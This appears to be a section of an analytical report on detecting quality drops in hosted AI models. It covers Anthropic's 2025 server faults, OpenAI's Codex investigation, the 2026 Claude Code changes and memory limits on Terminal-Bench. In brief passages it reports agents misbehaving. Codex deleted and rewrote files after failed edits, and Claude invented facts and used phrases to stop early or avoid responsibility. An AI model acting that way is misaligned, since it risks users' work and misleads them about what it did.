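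In the third row of the table, more than two thirds of the remaining variance comes from the session. An evaluator comparing two prompts on the same endpoint can remove much of this variance by alternating between them, so that a slow or faulty period affects both. Alternating helps less when the systems come from different providers, because their slow or faulty periods need not coincide. The evaluator then has to repeat the comparison on several days.

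## Three server faults behind Claude in August and September 2025

A fault in part of the service can make an endpoint's average differ between sessions. In August and September 2025, three faults at Anthropic damaged some of Claude's answers and left others normal. These were silent failures, because Claude kept answering throughout. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes each fault in unusual detail, so outsiders can compare what users saw with what happened on the servers.

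Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Customers can use the models through Anthropic's own apps and API or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The faults had little effect on the cloud services.

| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Bedrock and Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, with the fix complete by September 16 | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
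| Stray characters in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 (Opus), August 25 to September 2 (Sonnet) | Not affected |
| Most probable token dropped | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 to September 4 (Haiku) or September 12 (Opus) | Not affected |

### Short requests on long-context servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers that would let Sonnet 4 take in up to a million tokens at once. From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of the model's requests to these servers. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic says the misrouted requests got worse answers, but doesn't say how much worse or why.

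About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even a small share of misrouted requests could affect that many users. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one bad one. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had a long run of bad answers while most had none. Anthropic did not publish the number of bad answers per affected user.

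On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in the company's public incident log, listed the fault as resolved and gave September 4 as its last day. But according to the later report, Anthropic deployed the fix on September 4, and the rollout took until September 16 on its own platforms and longer on Bedrock. An evaluator who treated September 5 as the start of a fault-free period could have included affected answers in it.

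### Thai and Chinese characters in English answers

On August 25 Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A change meant to speed up the software sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and now checks for unexpected characters in the output when it deploys new software.

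The first public notice of a problem probably concerned this fault. Willison quotes the notice in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. It attributed the problem to an update to the software that runs the models, and said Opus 4.1 was affected for 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 on August 28. IsDown, a site that tracks service outages, copied the notice in *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) but lists a minor incident on August 29 that lasted about nine hours. That seems to be how long the notice stayed open, since the fault on Opus 4.1 was already over. Evaluators who match odd results to logged incidents should therefore use the times in the text of the notice.

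### A workaround that hid a compiler fault

The third fault was in the sampler. Claude's sampler chooses from only the most probable tokens, whose combined probability is typically 99% or 99.9%. To find them, it has to rank tokens whose scores are spread over many chips, which is slow. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, a faster method that finds most of the $K$ highest values but may miss a few. Chern, Hechtman and colleagues developed the method for Google's chips in *TPU-KNN* (2022) and guaranteed its expected recall. Expected recall is the average fraction of the true top $K$ that the method returns (*A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K*, 2025).

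Expected recall gives every token equal weight. A method that always missed the most probable of 40 tokens and found the other 39 would have a recall of 97.5%, but it would ruin the output. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4% and the first is missed, the sampler picks the second 60% of the time and the third 40%. According to Anthropic, the method it used makes mistakes only among the least probable tokens in normal operation.

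The fault stayed hidden for months:

1. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround.
2. Engineers later traced this to a mismatch in precision. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could disagree about which token ranked first. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4123 and 0.4121, for example, they are tied to three digits but not to four.
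3. On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that corrected the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Without it, approximate top-k sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations.

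Because batch size depends on other users' traffic, a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing that users' complaints about that model were consistent with the same fault. The incident log had also listed Sonnet 4 as affected. Anthropic's engineers never reproduced the fault on that model, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

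Because this fault had been masked, an evaluator who traced a drop in quality to August 26 would have had the right date but could have wrongly assumed that the fault was new. To repair it, Anthropic switched to an exact ranking method, which it warned might include different tokens near the probability cutoff. An evaluator who compared July with October might therefore find a small, harmless difference.

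The code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so engineers could compare them directly with the faulty output. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the software engineer Mike Hearn criticises an "apparent absence of unit tests" and points out that the company's published test for the compiler fault only prints results. Only the provider can check the ranking step directly. Such a check would avoid the noise of a benchmark, though it would still have to cover the right batch sizes.

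### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the faults

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its benchmarks did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company tries new versions on small groups of servers first, but this also missed the faults. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

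The faults overlapped, and each had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Anthropic says the result looked like "random, inconsistent degradation". Pandey and Singh argue in *Failure Atlas* that silent gateway bugs are rare in public records because most monitoring cannot detect them, not because they seldom happen.

Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests of the systems that serve customers. The continuous tests matter for routing errors because a test sent straight to a correctly configured server bypasses the faulty router.

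### How a partial fault disappears into an average

An outside evaluator who ran a benchmark would have measured a mixture of good and bad answers. If a fault affects a fraction $f$ of requests and lowers their accuracy by $d$, the average falls by

$$\delta=f\,d$$

Anthropic published no accuracy figures, but suppose that accuracy on misrouted requests fell 10 points from a baseline of 80%. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, average accuracy would have fallen by 1.6 points.

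To detect this drop, the evaluator compares two periods and wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real change. A simple version of the sample-size formula in Miller gives the number of independent requests for each period:

$$n=\frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $p$ is the baseline accuracy, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal quantiles for the two error rates. With $p=0.8$ and $\delta=0.016$, $n$ is about 9,800. The evaluator would have had to send almost three requests a second to collect that many in the worst hour. Spreading the requests over a week, which is good practice for estimating a typical score, would have mixed that hour with much milder ones.

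Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a fault that affects a twentieth as many requests takes 400 times as many test requests. At the original rate of 0.8%, the evaluator would need about 3.9 million requests per period.

A paired comparison, with the same questions in both periods, needs fewer requests. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that counts only flips, where an answer changes from right to wrong or the reverse. If accuracy has not changed, the two directions are equally likely. For small changes, the flip rate replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the formula. The paper gives 10% as a typical flip rate for models whose provider has altered them to run faster.

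| Share of requests affected | Drop in the average | Different questions each time | Same questions, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (worst hour) | 1.6 points | 9,800 | 3,100 |
| 0.8% (from August 5) | 0.08 points | 3.9 million | 1.2 million |
| 0.18% (peak on Bedrock) | 0.018 points | 77 million | 24 million |

In the first row, 3,100 questions would produce about 310 flips, about 180 from right to wrong and 130 from wrong to right. Questions that hardly ever flip make the test longer without adding information. Kübler and colleagues cut a large knowledge test almost in half by removing such questions, and kept most of the questions that flipped. The method needs a baseline, though, and an evaluator who started testing only after hearing the complaints would have had no baseline from before August 5.

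The second fault calls for a simple text search rather than a benchmark, because Thai characters almost never appear in a normal answer to an English question. If one answer in 1,000 contained any, searching about 3,000 answers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A change in the wording of answers can likewise take far fewer answers to detect than a change in accuracy.

### Sticky routing and the design effect

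These sample sizes assume independent requests, but sticky routing makes requests in the same session share a server. A test of 50 requests on one server reveals little about the others. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of requests per session and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two requests in the same session. If the results are unrelated, $D$ is 1 and nothing is lost. If all the requests in a session succeed or fail together, $D$ equals $m$, and the whole session is worth a single request. With 50 requests per session and a correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 5.9, so the sample is worth about a sixth of its size. The 9,800 requests become about 58,000.

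Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. On DROP, a reading test with roughly 16 questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. That is a design effect of about nine, which implies a correlation of more than 0.5.

Routing alone would have produced a much smaller correlation in the worked example. If 16% of sessions stay on a bad server and lose 10 points, the correlation is only about 0.008 and the design effect is 1.4, which raises the requirement to about 13,600 requests. A correlation of 0.1 would require a loss of nearly 40 points on the bad servers, or some other link between requests in the same session. Coding sessions usually have such a link, because each step builds on earlier ones, so one bad answer can spoil those that follow.

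Many short sessions are therefore better than a few long ones. Anthropic does not say whether its routing was tied to the conversation or to the customer's account. If it was tied to the account, new conversations would not have helped, and an evaluator would have needed several accounts.

### How two honest evaluators could disagree

Suppose two evaluators each send 500 questions in a single session during the worst hour, and the routing keeps each of them on one server. The first reaches a normal server and scores about 80%, while the second reaches a misconfigured one and scores about 70%. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the first evaluator confidently reports no problem and the second a serious decline. With 16% of sessions affected, one of two such evaluators would reach a normal server and the other a misconfigured one 27% of the time.

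Both margins cover only the variation within a session. If the evaluators had spread their questions over many servers, both would have expected a score of about 78.4%, but with 500 questions per period, each would have had only about a 10% chance of detecting the change. They would probably have agreed, incorrectly, that nothing was wrong.

Testers could also have seen different results depending on the route and model they used. On August 27, someone testing Opus 4.1 through Bedrock would have found no fault, while someone testing the same model through Anthropic's API could have received stray characters. A third person testing Haiku 3.5 could have encountered only the compiler fault.

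### Testing the suspicion of deliberate degradation

Many users believed the decline was intentional. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025), some suspected throttling or quantized models, while others blamed users' overlong conversations and increasingly complex code. A developer's blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), suggested that Anthropic might have lowered quality to manage load and "then lied about it", and demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. In its detailed report, Anthropic denied lowering quality to manage load: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

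Complaints alone could not establish that the servers were at fault. Willison notes that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compares Reddit posts from the 55 days before each Anthropic release with posts from the 55 days after. Opus 4.1 came out on August 5, the day the routing fault began, so the 55 days after its release include the whole incident. Any rise in complaints during that period could reflect the new model, the faults or disappointed expectations.

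The denial covers lowering quality in response to load, but not permanent changes that trade some accuracy for speed. Approximate top-k was one such change, and Anthropic stopped using it after the incident.

If Anthropic had been saving computing power at busy times, quality should have fallen in the same hours each week and recovered at night. An evaluator could have checked for this by sending the same questions every few hours for several weeks, as Tschisgale and Wulff did with GPT-4o. They propose running a local model as a control, because other users' traffic cannot affect it. Claude's weights are not public, so the control would have had to be a different model, which could only have ruled out a daily pattern in the harness or grader.

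A daily pattern would not have proved that Anthropic made Claude worse on purpose. The compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, so it could have made answers worse at certain hours without anyone choosing that. Finding no daily pattern would have been more informative, at least as evidence against the claim that Anthropic throttled Claude at peak times. A stray-character problem that starts on one day and continues through quiet nights fits a bad deployment much better than deliberate throttling.

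Comparing Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's API and on Bedrock would have helped to locate the problem. If the model did worse on Anthropic's API than on Bedrock from August 25 but not before, the likely cause would be something in Anthropic's own service. The comparison would not show whether that cause was a fault or a deliberate change, such as serving a quantized copy of the model.

Later work on chatbots shows that outsiders can date such changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same political questions to several models twice a day. On some days Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, as August 2026 instead of January, and its answers to the other questions changed on exactly those days. Two unrelated signals that change together are much stronger evidence of such a change than a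 dip in one score. The same study found that Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor's release, but the timing alone does not explain why.

Anthropic's report partly met the blogger's demands by giving routing percentages and dates, but it left out the change logs. An evaluator with timestamped answers from that summer could test the report's account by checking whether stray characters in Sonnet 4's output began on August 25 and stopped on September 2. A cluster on August 15 would mean that the account was incomplete. Few people kept such records. When suspicions that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude returned in April 2026, users were again trading anecdotes, prompts and benchmark scores, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

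## Two investigations of coding assistants that seemed to get worse

The complaints of April 2026 had some basis, and on April 23 Anthropic traced them to three changes in Claude Code. Six months earlier, OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about its coding assistant, Codex, and found several small problems but no main cause. Both assistants read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, so a change in the program around the model can easily look like a change in the model.

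### How OpenAI searched for a fault in Codex

Complaints about Codex grew around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15, 2025. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that about two thirds of tasks now hung or failed. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), OpenAI saw no such decline in its own use of Codex or in its main product statistics, but it had a team of engineers spend a week looking for one full-time.

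OpenAI first moved all its staff to the setup that customers used. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of software on for some users and off for others, and planned to remove 80 more. Sixty independent on-off switches allow about $10^{18}$ combinations, so two customers with the same model and the same version of Codex could have been running different software.

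A new feedback command let the engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and they sorted more than 100 reports a day. They ran evaluations on each type of hardware and on every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards. They also looked for links between how many users came back each hour and factors such as hardware, software version, time of day and subscription plan. This last method is more convincing for hardware than for plans, because users on old and new machines should be similar if the load balancer assigns requests regardless of user, whereas people who pay for different plans probably use Codex differently.

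### Several small problems and no large one

Some of the older hardware did slightly worse in the evaluations, and the data on returning users gave this finding some support. OpenAI took that hardware out of service but did not publish how much worse it did.

A second problem was compaction. When a conversation nearly fills the context window (the most text a model can take in at once), Codex has the model summarise the conversation and start again from the summary. After several compactions, the model was working from summaries of summaries. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used compaction.

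The third was a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the sampler to tokens that fit a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes changed language mid-sentence. In one case, an English answer about a block of code ended in Korean. According to OpenAI, the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so an outside evaluator would have needed at least 1,200 sessions for a 95% chance of including an affected one.

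Misconfigured servers had caused stray Thai and Chinese characters to appear in Claude's answers that summer, so this symptom does not identify the layer at fault. Forgetfulness does not identify it either, because it can result from compaction or from a harness that overwrites stored messages, as Pandey and Singh found in their own harness.

Other problems came from the model. When it failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which risked losing the file if it was interrupted in between. It also retried slow commands with longer and longer time limits, which users experienced as delay.

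The engineers also ruled out several possible causes. They reviewed more than 100 code changes to the API that Codex uses and compared the tokens that different versions had sent to the model. The only difference was two extra line breaks around the list of tools, which did not affect performance. Neither web search nor two months of prompt changes had caused a decline.

Tibo concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints, but the list of small ones was incomplete. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes another fault, which first shipped in version 0.43.0 on October 1, 2025. When Codex started another program, it removed settings that tell the program where to find shared code libraries. The program could then load a slower substitute without reporting a clear error. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. OpenAI's version tests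 had covered the faulty release, but a test machine that did not rely on those settings would have shown no difference. The fault came too late to explain the September complaints, though it could have added to those in October.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and mechanisms of the three changes.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models |
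|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn after an hour's pause | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. Anthropic lowered the default to medium and told users in a dialog box. Users could switch back, but most didn't.

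The second change was meant to save time and money:

1. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits.
2. Anthropic's servers keep recent input in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long pause the cached copy is gone and the server has to process the whole conversation again.
3. To shorten that one request, engineers had Claude Code drop the older reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour.
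4. A bug left this instruction switched on. Every later request in the session kept only the most recent block of reasoning.

Claude kept working but gradually lost its record of why it had done things, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. The shortened history also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

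The third change was an instruction to the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it on the day it released Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

The tests did detect the effect of the first change, showing slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. Anthropic accepted the loss in return for speed, a choice it later called wrong. The company also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true of the weights, but anyone evaluating Claude Code as a product received less reasoning because Anthropic chose to reduce it.

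The caching fault got through human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and a benchmark that runs each task from start to finish never leaves a session idle that long. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Ordinary users could easily run into it. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, counted 11 of these idle sessions open at the time and estimated that he did more of his prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

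Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks and saw no decline. During the investigation it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means three percentage points from a baseline of 80%, then by the earlier formula, detecting it reliably takes about 2,800 independent tasks per version, or about 870 if both versions get the same tasks and 10% of the results flip. An outsider running 50 tasks a day would have needed eight weeks to reach 2,800, but the limit was in force for four days. It is therefore unsurprising that an independent daily benchmark of Claude Code showed nothing unusual in early April, as *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) notes.

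Anthropic says the API was unaffected because all three changes altered what Claude Code sent to it: a lower effort value, an instruction to discard old reasoning and an extra line in the system prompt. The servers carried out those requests correctly. Developers who called the API from their own programs chose these settings themselves, so they would have seen no change. But the changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents. Evaluators who built a harness on the SDK could have received them while believing they were testing only the model.

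### What one set of session logs showed

Claude Code saves a transcript of every session on the user's computer, so an outsider can look back at how it behaved. VentureBeat reports that on April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 session files with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is a version with the same totals, and it adds that Claude wrote the report from benvanik's own logs. The sample is large, but it seems to cover one person's work on four projects, and the model being investigated did the analysis.

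The audit had to estimate how much Claude was thinking because Anthropic began hiding the reasoning from these transcripts on March 5. Each thinking block still carried a signature, which McCanna's *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* describes as the encrypted reasoning. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and visible text, the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.97. Based on signature length, the audit estimated that the typical block shrank by 67%, from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month. The true amounts are uncertain because the visible text was only a summary of the reasoning.

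Claude's behaviour also changed. The table shows how many files it read for each file it edited, alongside the changes Anthropic has acknowledged.

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Change that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; hiding of reasoning begins |
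| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Caching fault begins |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

The audit blamed the decline on the hiding of reasoning and said the two matched "precisely". Its own estimates contradict this, since they put the typical block of reasoning at about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 after the hiding was complete. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the change affected only the display, which is consistent with the estimates.

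The audit's symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds, but most of the decline came before March 4, when the first of the three changes took effect. The caching fault overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and the length limit arrived two weeks after Laurenzo's post. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo also said the team had been working at maximum effort for some time. If so, the lower default effort would not have affected those sessions. Anthropic's account confirms that Claude Code got worse in March and April but explains little of what this audit measured.

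Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think on each turn, fits the dates better. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, examined five sessions from another user who had complained. All the requests had been sent at high effort, but Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Cherny suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount of reasoning. One user reported a huge improvement with it, but the user who had supplied the sessions reported similarly poor results. Anthropic's later report doesn't mention adaptive thinking. The feature can't explain everything, because the biggest drop in the table, from 21.8 to 6.3, came before it became the default. That drop may only reflect the large amount of reading that new work often begins with.

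Other parts of the audit are weaker. One script searched for phrases Claude used when trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, and it fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But its author added each phrase after an incident, so the script could not have caught the same behaviour earlier. The audit also reports that reasoning varied much more by hour of day after March 8, and presents this as a sign of rationing. Typical signatures were 2.6 times as long in the highest hour as in the lowest before that date, and 8.8 times as long afterwards. That increase comes from two hours with only 13 and 50 blocks. Without them, the later ratio is also 2.6.

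### Removing one component at a time

Anthropic found the harm from the length limit by ablation, in which engineers removed lines from the system prompt and reran the evaluations to measure what changed. OpenAI instead removed 60 flags to reduce the number of possible sources of a fault. If Codex had suddenly improved, nobody would have known which flag was responsible. Engineers could then have found a single faulty flag in about six rounds of testing by restoring half of the remaining candidates each time.

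Removing one part of a prompt at a time can mislead when the parts interact. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Suppose instructions A and B are harmless alone but together lower a score from 80 to 77. Removing either one restores the score to 80, so an engineer who removes A first may blame A alone. If A and B are each enough to lower the score to 77, removing only one changes nothing, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that neither is at fault.

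Evaluators can do some of this from outside when they suspect the product layer. benvanik ran a proxy, a program that records the traffic between Claude Code and the API, to check what the servers were returning. An evaluator who captures a request this way can resend it through the API with a higher effort value or without one line of the prompt, and repeat each version often enough to average out sampling variation. The weights stay the same, so a consistent difference must come from the altered setting. Such differences can be large. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that OpenAI's models scored higher in Codex than with a bare command line, with gains ranging from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5.

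Installing an older version of the assistant is another useful test, as OpenAI's comparison of versions suggests. If the old version does clearly better on the same tasks on the same day, the problem is in the newer program. If both do badly, the cause could be the model, the servers or a flag that the company controls remotely, and an outsider can't remove any of these.

### When users change their habits

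OpenAI also found that customers were connecting Codex to more outside tools, and that simpler setups scored better in its evaluations. A change in how people use a product can lower its average performance even if the product stays the same. Suppose an assistant completes 80% of tasks in ordinary sessions and 60% in sessions with repeated compaction. If those sessions grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall rate falls from 78% to 74%. An evaluator can check for this by comparing sessions of the same kind, or by running a fixed set of tasks throughout. OpenAI's own evidence of such a shift is mixed, since it reports more compaction but also says that session length held fairly steady.

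The logs in the audit have the same problem. In February benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time, but by early March this had risen to five to ten or more across ten projects. More parallel work leaves less time to supervise each session, and new projects call for different amounts of reading and editing. The audit allows for this when it discusses costs but not when it compares behaviour. The move to parallel sessions cannot explain the February decline, which came first, but it could have contributed to the twelvefold rise in how often the user interrupted Claude. Many February requests are probably missing from the cost comparison, which counts 80 times as many API requests in March as in February. The February figures show 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts, although a prompt normally needs at least one request.

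Axios mentions the theory that users had simply grown used to Claude and noticed its flaws more. This might explain some of the extra frustration in benvanik's prompts, but not why a model would read fewer files before editing them.

Testers can make the same mistake with a benchmark. On April 12 the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its hallucination test, and called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model. VentureBeat reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell by about two points.

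Both companies investigated themselves, and neither published the data behind its evaluations. Anthropic's explanation also changed. In early April, while the caching fault was still active, Cherny attributed the complaints to adaptive thinking and the lower default effort. Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's response that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure at peak hours, but that the faults in Claude Code had specific technical causes. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's reasons for lowering the default. To check its statement that the API was unaffected, they would need dated results from a fixed set of API tests that began before March 4.

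## A coding benchmark run under six memory and processor limits

A coding agent also depends on the computer that runs its commands. If that computer has too little memory, a test can end early even though the model and the API work normally. Anthropic measured this effect in February 2026 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or speeding up a database query. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that Anthropic's scores did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors on its machines, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

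### How a brief spike can end a run

Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software that shares a physical machine with other containers. Two settings control a container's memory. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the machine reserves for it, and the kill threshold is the amount at which the system shuts it down. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task, and Anthropic's cluster used that amount for both settings. If both are 2 GB, the system shuts down a container that needs 2.1 GB for one second. With a kill threshold of 6 GB, the container would keep running.

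Coding agents cause many such spikes. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured agents' memory use every second with no limits. The agent program needed only about 185 MB, but commands such as running a test suite raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. A kill threshold near the average would have ended that run, while reserving enough memory for the peak would have left most of it unused almost all the time.

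The company that hosts runs for the Terminal-Bench leaderboard lets containers briefly exceed their allocation. Two evaluators using the same recommended amounts can therefore give agents different tests if only one of them allows this. Limits can also go unenforced, as did the recorded limit of 8 GiB per container in *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage computing workloads.

### From strict limits to no cap

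Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Under the strictest setting, 1x, each container was guaranteed the recommended resources and killed if it exceeded them. The next four settings progressively raised the limit, and the last removed it. The table shows three of these settings.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with 1x |
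|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Between 1x and 3x, the fall in errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the change in success rate was not (p = 0.40). Anthropic found that most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was pursuing an approach that did not lead to a solution when it hit the limit. The full 6-point rise in success rate from 1x to no cap was significant (p < 0.01).

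### How much avoided crashes can explain

Between 3x and no cap, errors fell by 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Each avoided crash can add at most one success, so avoided crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of the rise. The other two points or so must come from runs that would have failed at 3x without crashing.

According to Anthropic, extra resources helped because they let agents install large packages, start expensive processes and run tests that need a lot of memory. Success rose significantly on two tasks in particular, translating a statistical program from R to Python and building a C compiler. A higher processor limit may also have let some runs finish in time, because a program that reaches its limit normally slows down instead of crashing. Anthropic did not report the effects of memory and processor capacity separately.

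From 1x to 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points but success rose by only about 2, which could be chance, so many of the avoided crashes did not become successes. Comparing only 1x with no cap would have misleadingly suggested that nearly all of them did, because errors fell by 5.3 points and success rose by 6.

Anthropic also ran 227 bug-fixing problems from SWE-bench ten times each at several memory settings, up to five times the baseline. Scores rose steadily with memory, but only by 1.54 points in total, which Anthropic expected because these tasks need fewer resources. With 2,270 runs per setting and the within-question variance of 0.08 used in earlier examples, the standard error of that difference is 0.84 points, so the difference alone falls just short of statistical significance. The steady rise across settings is some further evidence that the effect is real.

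### Where noise ends and ability begins

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which need much less memory.

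Either more memory or an approach that used less of it would have prevented the failure, so both the infrastructure and the model count as causes under the attribution test. Which one matters depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. The crash is noise if the aim is to measure whether a model can fit a Bayesian network, but it is a fair result if the aim is to measure whether an agent can work on a small server, as long as the agent could find out the limit and respond to it. A programmer whose installation failed would try something smaller, but an agent can't do that if the system shuts down its whole container. A fairer test would stop only the installation and return an error message.

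*Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, separates infrastructure noise from model behaviour by cause. It excludes runs interrupted by an outside API failure but scores runs in which the agent itself used up the memory.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guarantee and the kill threshold separately, and set the threshold so that scores at the two levels are within noise of each other. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a threshold of three times the guarantee. But in a small experiment, almost any threshold would meet this standard, because the noise would be large. Evaluators should first decide how large a difference matters, such as one point, and then collect enough runs to rule out a difference that large.

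In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a different rule when they repaired the benchmark for version 2.1. They found resource or other environment problems in eight of the 89 tasks, and raised the limits that were too tight to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. This ensures that each task is solvable, but another valid solution may still need more memory than the limit allows.

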